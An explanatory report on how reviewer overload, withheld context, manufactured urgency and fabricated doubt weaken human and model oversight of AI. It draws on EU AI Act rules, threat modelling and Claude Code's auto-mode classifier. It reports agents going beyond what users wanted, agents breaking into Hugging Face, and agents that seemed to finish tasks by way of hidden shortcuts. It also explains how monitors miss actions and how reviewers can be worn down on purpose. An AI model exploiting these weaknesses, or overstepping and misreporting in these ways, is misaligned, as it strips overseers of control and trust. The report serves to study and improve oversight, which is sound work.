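# How overload, missing context, false urgency and invented doubt weaken the oversight of AI

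## What oversight needs and four ways it fails

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar in Germany, defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as monitoring and intervening in tasks that AI supports, usually while the system is running, to reduce risk sufficiently. More broadly, oversight means watching an AI system or its developer, judging what one sees, and being able to intervene. The reviewer is the person or program that makes an oversight decision, such as approving an action or accepting a safety report.

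European law will soon require human oversight for some AI systems, but the evidence that such oversight works is mixed. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Reviewers have limited attention, see only part of what happens, work to deadlines and must judge evidence that is seldom conclusive. Any of these limits can weaken an organisation's oversight, whether or not an adversary exploits it.

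### Who oversees, and what they can stop

Users see little beyond their own dealings with a system, and they can stop using it or complain. Langer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not require private users to oversee AI. Even so, users who compare their experiences sometimes document harms that formal audits miss.

The operator, the organisation that uses the system, sees live inputs and outputs and can usually override a result or switch the system off, but it often knows little about how the developer built and tested the model. A safety team inside the developer knows far more about that and can argue for delaying a release, but it answers to the managers whose product it would delay. Outside evaluators see what the developer lets them see, and many can only advise. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had such an advisory group in 2020, when its grading algorithm gave about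 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Regulators have more formal power and usually get involved later. The amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament lets the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the AI Act, order access to the systems it supervises, enter business premises, copy and seal records, and bring in outside auditors. The office can also impose fines and have a system withdrawn from the market. If it simply requests information, a company may decline, but any answer the company gives must be correct and not misleading.

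Other AI models do a growing share of the monitoring. A monitoring model can read every action, block some and send others to a person, which is called escalation. It can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless action as dangerous, or it can let a dangerous action through, which is called a miss. Tuning a given monitor to miss less makes it raise more false alarms, which people then have to work through.

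### The four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that oversight is effective if and only if the reviewer meets four conditions. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive the conditions from what a person would need to do that reliably.

One requirement for effective oversight is "epistemic access", or knowledge of the system and the situation. The reviewer must know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help, but doesn't need perfect knowledge. Another requirement is "causal power", or the ability to intervene. A reviewer doesn't have this power if, for example, the stop button has no effect.

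Self-control means the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of driverless cars, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. In a similar case in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators faulted the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to keep her attention on the road.

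Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. In the extreme case, a reviewer lacks these intentions out of ill will, but a conflict of roles is more common. For example, a personnel manager who must both check a hiring system for unfairness and deliver the best-ranked candidates has a reason to leave the ranking unchanged.

On this account, a person who has knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible for the result, and one who also has fitting intentions is an effective reviewer. It seems to follow that signing an approval without knowing the decisive facts does not make a person responsible for the harm. All four requirements are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that considerable empirical work is needed to establish which working conditions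 help or hinder which requirement.

### One payment, four failures

A hypothetical company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, but a clerk must approve every payment above €5,000. The agent asks to pay a regular supplier €48,000 into a bank account the supplier has never used before.

The clerk may face overload, which is a demand for more review than the reviewer can do properly, whatever its cause. If 400 requests arrive in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds, but a phone call to confirm bank details takes ten minutes. Because nearly all the requests are harmless, the clerk may also develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many similar approvals. Overload first weakens self-control, because the clerk can no longer concentrate on the task, and then knowledge, because there is no time to acquire it. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to both.

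Now suppose the queue is short and the clerk is fresh. The screen shows the right supplier, invoice and amount, but not that the account number changed yesterday. Context withholding means keeping back information that would change the reviewer's judgment, even if everything said is true. It deprives the reviewer of knowledge but leaves the other conditions for oversight intact, which makes it hard for the reviewer to notice. The clerk is able and willing to reject the payment but doesn't know there is a reason to.

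In another case, the screen does show the new account, along with a note that the money must leave by five o'clock or deliveries will stop, although the contract allows thirty days. Manufactured urgency is time pressure that comes from someone's choice rather than the situation, and that causes review to be shortened or skipped. It reduces the reviewer's knowledge and can also reduce their power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues point out that an override available for only a split second is no override. The clerk can still reject the payment, but can no longer take the useful option of holding it until someone has phoned the supplier. Many deadlines are real, and to tell whether this one is, the clerk would have to ask who set it and what happens if it passes.

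In the last version, the clerk has time, sees the change and queries it. Someone replies that the supplier's bank may have merged with another, that the display may be faulty, and that the records are inconsistent and nobody can be sure. No evidence supports any of this. Fabricated uncertainty is doubt that someone raises without good grounds, so that a reviewer cannot or will not reach a conclusion. It damages the clerk's knowledge if it leaves them unable to conclude, and affects their intentions if it gives them a respectable reason to let the matter go. A rule that reviewers must justify every override in writing can make this worse, because invented doubt takes away their explanation for rejecting an output. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people under such a rule may let an output stand if they think they have no good explanation for rejecting it.

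### Oversight as a target

If safety depends on the reviewer, anyone who wants to do harm through an AI system has a reason to target the reviewer. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight adds to an AI operation's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could try to get in or interfere. They examine this attack surface with threat modelling, a standard method for finding weaknesses in software. Most of them work at Germany's national cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security.

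The method starts with a diagram of how data flows. In the paper's diagram, users send inputs to the AI system and receive outputs. The system sends operating data to the oversight staff, who can send interventions back, and a separate IT system helps the staff interpret what they see. The staff report to superiors and take instructions from them, an external advisory board supplies guidelines, and users can send complaints directly to the staff. Five boundaries separate parties with different rights. Four of them involve the oversight staff, and the fifth is between the users and the AI system.

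Ditz and colleagues next list the assets to protect: login credentials, user data, the usual goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability), and the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. They then go through STRIDE, an established checklist whose name is an acronym of six categories of threat.

| STRIDE category | What it covers | Conditions at risk, according to Ditz and colleagues |
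|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acting under someone else's identity | Self-control |
| Tampering | Altering data, messages or the system itself | Knowledge |
| Repudiation | Forbidden operations that the records fail to track | All four, depending on the route |
| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | None directly; the loss is confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its proper users | Knowledge, power to intervene |
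| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more rights than the system's owner granted | Power to intervene |

Some of the assignments are debatable. For example, when someone else uses a reviewer's identity, the reviewer still controls their own actions but has lost control over actions taken under their name.

Ditz and colleagues analyse threats but count no incidents and test no working system. They call their list a starting point and leave it to whoever runs a real system to estimate how easy each threat is to carry out and how much damage it would do. The list also stays close to its origins in computer security. Its denial-of-service category covers flooded networks and crashed software but not a flood of requests that uses up a person's attention, so the model largely leaves out the clerk's kind of overload. Most of the countermeasures, such as intrusion detection, encryption and network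 management, protect machines too. Staff training is the main exception, and it deals chiefly with deception, bribery and coercion.

### Adversary, incentive or accident

STRIDE assumes an attacker, but many failures of oversight don't involve one. In the earlier example, the clerk sees the same payment screen, with the change of account missing, whatever the cause. A thief may have suppressed the warning. The product team may have dropped it because warnings slow people down and the software vendor earns a bonus for fast approvals. Or the form's designer may never have thought about changes of account.

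Oversight can fail without anyone wanting it to. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019, is a case of bad incentives. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many passed them without proper review because management had set targets for the number of notices and not for their accuracy. In Poland's public employment service, the causes were mixed. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to override it. But they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, which looks like poor design. Some local managers also created a bad incentive by discouraging or forbidding overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

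Intent is hard to prove, partly because the same visible facts fit all three causes, and partly because the suspected party usually holds the evidence that would distinguish them, such as internal messages, meeting notes and the reasons for a design choice. In a large organisation there may be no single intention to find. Intent is even harder to prove for an AI model, because observers have to infer any purpose from its behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe a related difficulty in proving automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For many decisions, nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been. If a court would struggle to establish what happened in the reviewer's own mind, it is unlikely to find a third party's motive easier to prove.

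Often a defence can work without anyone settling the cause of the failure. A screen that always shows recent changes of account works whether the problem comes from a thief, a vendor's incentive or a designer's oversight. So does a rule that holds a payment until someone has reviewed it. Two more general tools also work this way. An authenticated record is one whose origin and later integrity people can check without trusting whoever holds it, such as a log of account changes signed by the bank. Limited disclosure means revealing only what a check requires, or not telling the inspected party what the inspector will check, as when an auditor picks payments at random and does not announce which. The law can work this way too. Under the amended AI Act, a company faces a fine for supplying the AI Office with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, and the Council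 of the EU text bases the fine on what the company supplied, without mentioning why.

The cause still matters for blame and for what happens after the repair. A fault caused by accident tends to stay fixed, but a bad incentive will produce another fault elsewhere, and an adversary will look for one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with human oversight mainly in Article 14, which covers only "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Annex III). Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that pays invoices would probably not be among them.

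The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers either build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the Act's word for an operator, to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

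Sterz and colleagues find that these requirements cover knowledge, power and self-control but include almost nothing on fitting intentions. The article also does not specify how many decisions one reviewer may face or how long each should take. Automation bias is the only psychological weakness it mentions. The provider must enable awareness of this bias, but the bias itself arises at the deployer, which Laux and Ruschemeier call an asymmetry. A separate article does require deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

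None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. This amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Council of the EU text explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when its date arrives may stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

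## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software by acting on a computer. A language model proposes a step, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. Many steps are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. These commands can run a test or install a library, but they can also delete a folder or send a file to a stranger's server.

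The usual safeguard in a coding agent is to ask the user before acting. In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user approves or refuses, and can also set rules that allow particular kinds of command without asking. The user therefore reviews the agent's actions much as a clerk approves payments, but has a conflict of roles because they also want the work finished.

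### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, and cites the figure in its account of approval fatigue. A high approval rate alone does not prove fatigue, though the fatigue may well be real.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them for things the user would not want. A careful user refuses exactly those 70. A careless user refuses 70 at random, without reading any, and so approves about 65 of the bad requests. Both have an approval rate of 93%. Anthropic publishes its users' 93% approval rate without the number of prompts behind it, the time users spent on each one or the share that deserved a refusal, so readers can't tell which of the two its users resemble.

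Other measurements would be more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking how long each review takes. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the actions become more complicated, the reviewer's attention is probably slipping. A more direct test is to plant errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer misses, although the planted errors have to look like real ones and do no damage if someone approves them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

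An attentive answer can also be wrong. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI assistant share in various imagined situations. Participants often allowed too much or too little. The researchers then built a model that predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions alone. Such a model could spare people many prompts, but its accuracy measures agreement with their own choices, so it would also repeat their mistakes.

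### Auto mode

Claude Code users who tired of prompts originally had two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do but must be reconfigured for each new capability. Or they could switch off all prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode added a third option, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It has since become the starting mode on four of the subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newest versions also start in auto mode on any plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless the user has changed the setting, so approval prompts are now the exception for many users.

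Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can inspect the edits later. The classifier handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes the results because they may contain hostile text from a file or web page. As a result, the classifier lacks some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for instance, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

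The classifier decides in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The agent receives the reason for any block and usually finds a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

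Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported how it performed with the first stage alone and with both.

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

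The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets roughly three times as many dangerous actions through. It reduces the number of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 850 in 10,000 to about 40. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, so the limits of human patience still affect the system's design even though a model does the reviewing. By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent works in and the remote copies of the project linked to it. An organisation can cut false alarms further by listing other servers and storage it trusts, but each addition also widens the range of actions that can pass.

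The 17% figure is the most important one, but it is based on the least data. It corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. All the real actions came from Anthropic's staff, and the classifier ran on one model, Sonnet 4.6.

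In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Asking the agent to tidy up a set of proposed changes, for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users who review actions themselves have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement on having no prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully approves every action. It also says that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

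Nobody has published the miss rate of people answering prompts during ordinary work. The 52 actions can't be used to estimate it, because an action could be included in the set because an employee had refused it. Without that rate, nobody can say whether the typical user became less or more safe when auto mode became the default.

### Model reviewers and long inputs

The classifier doesn't get bored, and it evaluates each action separately, so the four-hundredth request of the day gets the same treatment as the first. But a model may still have a limit on how much material it can process well at one time, and the record of a coding session can be very long.

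In Anthropic's design tests, the classifier did worse on the test set of actions that went too far when engineers also gave it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the decision. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested the effect of session length directly, using seven models to monitor artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of the models were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. The average across all seven declined smoothly with length, but no individual model followed that pattern. In another condition, the sessions were designed so that nothing in the record distinguished acceptable cases from unacceptable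 ones. The monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, which is about chance. Even unlimited capacity would not have helped, because the information they needed was missing.

A model reviewer therefore doesn't get tired, but it may still reach the capacity limit, depending on the model. The sessions in this experiment followed a fixed pattern and were not real programming work, so the results don't show at what session length a product like Claude Code would run into trouble. They do show why developers should test their monitors on sessions as long as those in actual use. Anthropic's published error rates do not separate short sessions from long ones.

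Another limit is that reasoning takes time and computing power, so Anthropic's classifier reasons only about actions that its quick first stage has flagged. Cases that the models can't settle still go to people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight becoming overloaded faster than humans can intervene as one way that multi-agent systems can fail.

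### A simulated reviewer who tires

If human attention is limited, somebody has to decide how much of it each request deserves. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulated this choice. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines a guard program that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets actions below a chosen threshold proceed and escalates the rest to a human reviewer, whose reliability follows this formula:

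r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, l − C))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, the chance that they stop a dangerous action. The load, l, is the number of requests they have handled so far, and the capacity, C, is the number they can handle before they start to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, and reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request. At a load of 45 the reviewer is 20 requests over capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, and four in ten dangerous actions get past. Reliability falls to 0.2 at a load of 65 and stays there.

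Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen because they are hard to judge. He labelled 42 safe. The other 83, which needed either a person's approval or an outright block, count as dangerous. A dangerous action passes if the guard lets it proceed, or if the guard escalates it and the tired reviewer approves it.

Escalating every action stops the guard from letting dangerous ones through unreviewed, but it sends the reviewer 125 requests, and the reviewer is least reliable on the last 60. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 52% of them would pass according to the formula. Turan reports 57%, presumably because more of them come late in his queue. When the guard escalates 64% of the actions, the reviewer gets only 80 requests, and 42% of the dangerous actions pass, including those the guard lets through. That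 is about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 47 when everything is escalated.

| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing fewer requests can catch more dangerous actions, because removing one harmless request from the front of the queue moves every later request up a place. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability rises by two percentage points on each of the 40 requests that fall on the downward slope. About 27 of those are dangerous, so on average the reviewer catches half a dangerous action more for each harmless request removed.

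The gain depends entirely on which requests the guard removes. If it removed them at random, every cut would make things worse, because even the most tired reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. So a guard with poor judgment can't help an overloaded reviewer by escalating fewer requests.

The percentages do not describe a real workplace. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and he says the result follows from that assumption. He also chose the slope, the lowest reliability and the three capacities. His reviewer never recovers, so breaks and shift changes would have no effect. The reviewer also starts out perfect, which is why Turan regards his figures as lower bounds. Two thirds of the actions are dangerous, whereas a real reviewer would mostly see harmless ones. The general pattern, in which safety first rises and then falls as escalation increases, is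 more plausible than any of the numbers, but Turan says it would take a study of real reviewers to confirm it.

The labels are another weakness, because one author assigned all 125. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one concerned with strict compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time. These reviewers were also simulated, but the disagreement is plausible, and people who disagree about which actions are dangerous will also disagree about how many dangerous actions got through.

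Turan penalized missing an action that should have been blocked 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. On the assumption that the human reviewer is always right, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. A less extreme ratio could change this result. But a designer who ignores reviewer fatigue and penalizes misses heavily will tend to overload the reviewer while trying to be careful. In the same simulation, sending fewer routine actions for review also made it harder for an adversary to exhaust the reviewer on purpose.

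### Alarm limits in industry

Operators of chemical plants and refineries faced a similar problem decades earlier. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut, the screens gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but would not by themselves have shown them that the valve was shut.

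Engineers later set targets for how many alarms an operator should have to handle. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 (the current fourth edition is *Alarm Systems*, 2024), and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. According to ABB, which makes industrial control systems, EEMUA 191 set a target of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It also recommended that only 5% of alarms be high priority and 15% medium, so that an operator can see which to deal with first.

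A safety paper published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws on the two documents to define an alarm flood. A flood starts when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. The magazine also reports that EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 set the long-term limit at 12 alarms an hour. The clerk with 400 payment requests in an eight-hour day gets 50 an hour, more than four times that limit.

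These limits are informed judgments, based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. They also don't transfer directly to coding agents, because answering a prompt about a familiar test command takes seconds, while an alarm may require an operator to diagnose a fault. But the IChemE paper describes an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act. Most approval prompts wouldn't fit that description, because they concern harmless actions and require only a click. An engineer applying refinery standards would want to remove most of them before asking anyone to pay closer attention.

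Good advice about how many alerts to send does not guarantee a good response to any one of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### How developers oversee agents

Approval prompts depend on someone watching while the agent works. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning of their own accord, and the few who opened its logs only glanced at them. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task running unusually long. One developer said that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions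 and start again.

Developers put their effort in before and after the agent ran. Beforehand, some listed things the agent must never do, drew up a plan with it, or split a large task into small pieces that were easy to check. Others accepted the default settings. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers didn't monitor the agent live because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes a simple job quickly leaves little to watch. If so, skipping live monitoring is partly a sensible division of labour. It becomes riskier as people hand over longer and more complex tasks.

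Developers mainly checked the agent's work afterwards, by reviewing the finished code. They were stricter when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Developers repeatedly met two difficulties. They understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and even a small change to it could take a long time. They also had to review the code again whenever they asked the agent for a correction, in case it had changed something else.

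The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time, but an agent may depart from its plan, and a test checks only what its writer thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The researchers did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

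The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before Anthropic introduced auto mode. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because of confidentiality agreements. The developers were also heavy users with good resources, so less experienced people may well do worse.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents perform ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under set conditions and then examines the outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching continuously. Closer review showed that some tasks an agent appeared to have completed relied on a shortcut or misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button or approval prompt offers only the appearance of supervision if the user can't tell what the agent has done.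 They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

Samir Passi co-authored both studies and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be. The laboratory is also unusual, since its staff study agents for a living and have strong reason to examine failures closely.

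### Keeping the reviewer able to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent not only tires reviewers but also wears down the skills that oversight requires. A reviewer needs to understand the task, keep track of what the agent is doing and judge it critically. People keep these skills by using them, but the agent takes over the work that would give them practice. The paper draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an industrial process is automated, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator must still step in at the rare moments that demand the most skill.

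Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such outputs, which are harder to review critically, and reviewers will then do even worse. Each step is plausible, but they present the loop as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a working system. Much of their evidence on declining skill is also indirect, including developers' own accounts and a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

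They propose measures of six kinds, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them:

- Deliberate friction, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Better choice of decisions, so that people approve only what needs human judgment and can review related actions together.
- Monitoring of the reviewers, through planted errors and review times.
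- Training, including regular practice at doing the work without AI.
- Workload limits, with breaks, rotation and shifts.
- Role design, so that the reviewer has the right expertise and doesn't gain from approving the output.

Some of these conflict. A question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" makes a reviewer think, but it also takes time and effort, and in Turan's model it would bring fatigue on sooner. It seems best to reduce the number of decisions first and add friction only to those that remain. Auto mode does the first. But a user who gets a prompt only after the classifier has blocked twenty actions may have lost track of the session, which is Bainbridge's problem again.

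One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user must follow a multi-step plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than judging search results, but not that nobody can learn to do it. Only studies that follow the same reviewers over months could settle whether people can.

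The authors partly accept another objection, that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will solve the problem. But explanations can be wrong, people seldom study them closely, and better tools can't make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues support this argument, because the developers could already read the agents' reasoning and mostly didn't.

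The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations call for oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences alone can produce such alignment, since people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. They think developers could still use approvals for training if they checked them against an independent measure of review quality.

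The proposals also face a commercial obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like systems less when those systems are designed to reduce overreliance. Companies that sell coding agents therefore have a reason to remove friction even where it would help, and the organisations that use the agents may have to insist on keeping it.

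## AI-generated security reports at curl

curl is an open-source program for moving data over the internet, which means that anyone may read and reuse its code. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in devices that include phones, cars and televisions. Outsiders who find a security flaw in curl report it to the project's security team. The team decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, which is a flaw an attacker could exploit, an ordinary bug, or nothing at all.

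In April 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform for receiving such reports. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 because its reviewers were spending much of their time on reports that looked serious but were wrong.

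### From 15% confirmed to under 5%

The team confirmed a little over 15% of reports as vulnerabilities before 2025, but less than 5% in 2025. Stenberg mainly blames "AI slop", meaning worthless reports that people generate with a language model and send without checking. But *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that obvious slop made up only about 20% of reports in the first half of 2025. Roughly three quarters were neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those senders too. He also suggested that researchers had already found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years, which would have lowered the share of confirmed reports even without AI.

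About two reports a week arrived during that half-year. Each one occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Eight reports arrived in the week before Stenberg published these figures, which would take 12 to 96 person-hours at the same rate. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that a colleague might have only three hours a week for it.

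In January 2026 the curl project decided to end the bounty, and on the 14th Stenberg proposed removing it from the project's documentation. That week had begun with seven reports in sixteen hours, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of 16 January 2026. The team took a good while to work through them. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. By then the project had received twenty reports in just over two weeks.

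All these figures come from Stenberg, who handled much of the workload, and his team decides what counts as a vulnerability. Outsiders can check some of its decisions because the project published every report from the bounty's last year, including rejected ones.

### The cost of refuting a report

Asking a language model for a security problem to report takes almost no effort, Stenberg says in the slides for one of his talks. Refuting the answer takes much more work. A reviewer has to find the code in question, work out what the report claims, and check whether an attacker could reach the supposed flaw. One working demonstration is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, but to reject a report the team must satisfy itself that no such attack would work. Stenberg complains that some senders then go to extreme lengths to dispute the verdict. A long and detailed report used to show that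 someone had put in effort, but a model can now produce one in moments.

When 5% of reports are real, the team spends between 30 and 240 hours on assessment for each vulnerability it confirms. At 15%, it spends between 10 and 80 hours. By contrast, a sender spent perhaps a few minutes on a report. The bounty paid about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability on average, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of success was worth more than $11. A rejected report did the sender little harm, because although HackerOne lowers the user's reputation score, a new user can simply open another account.

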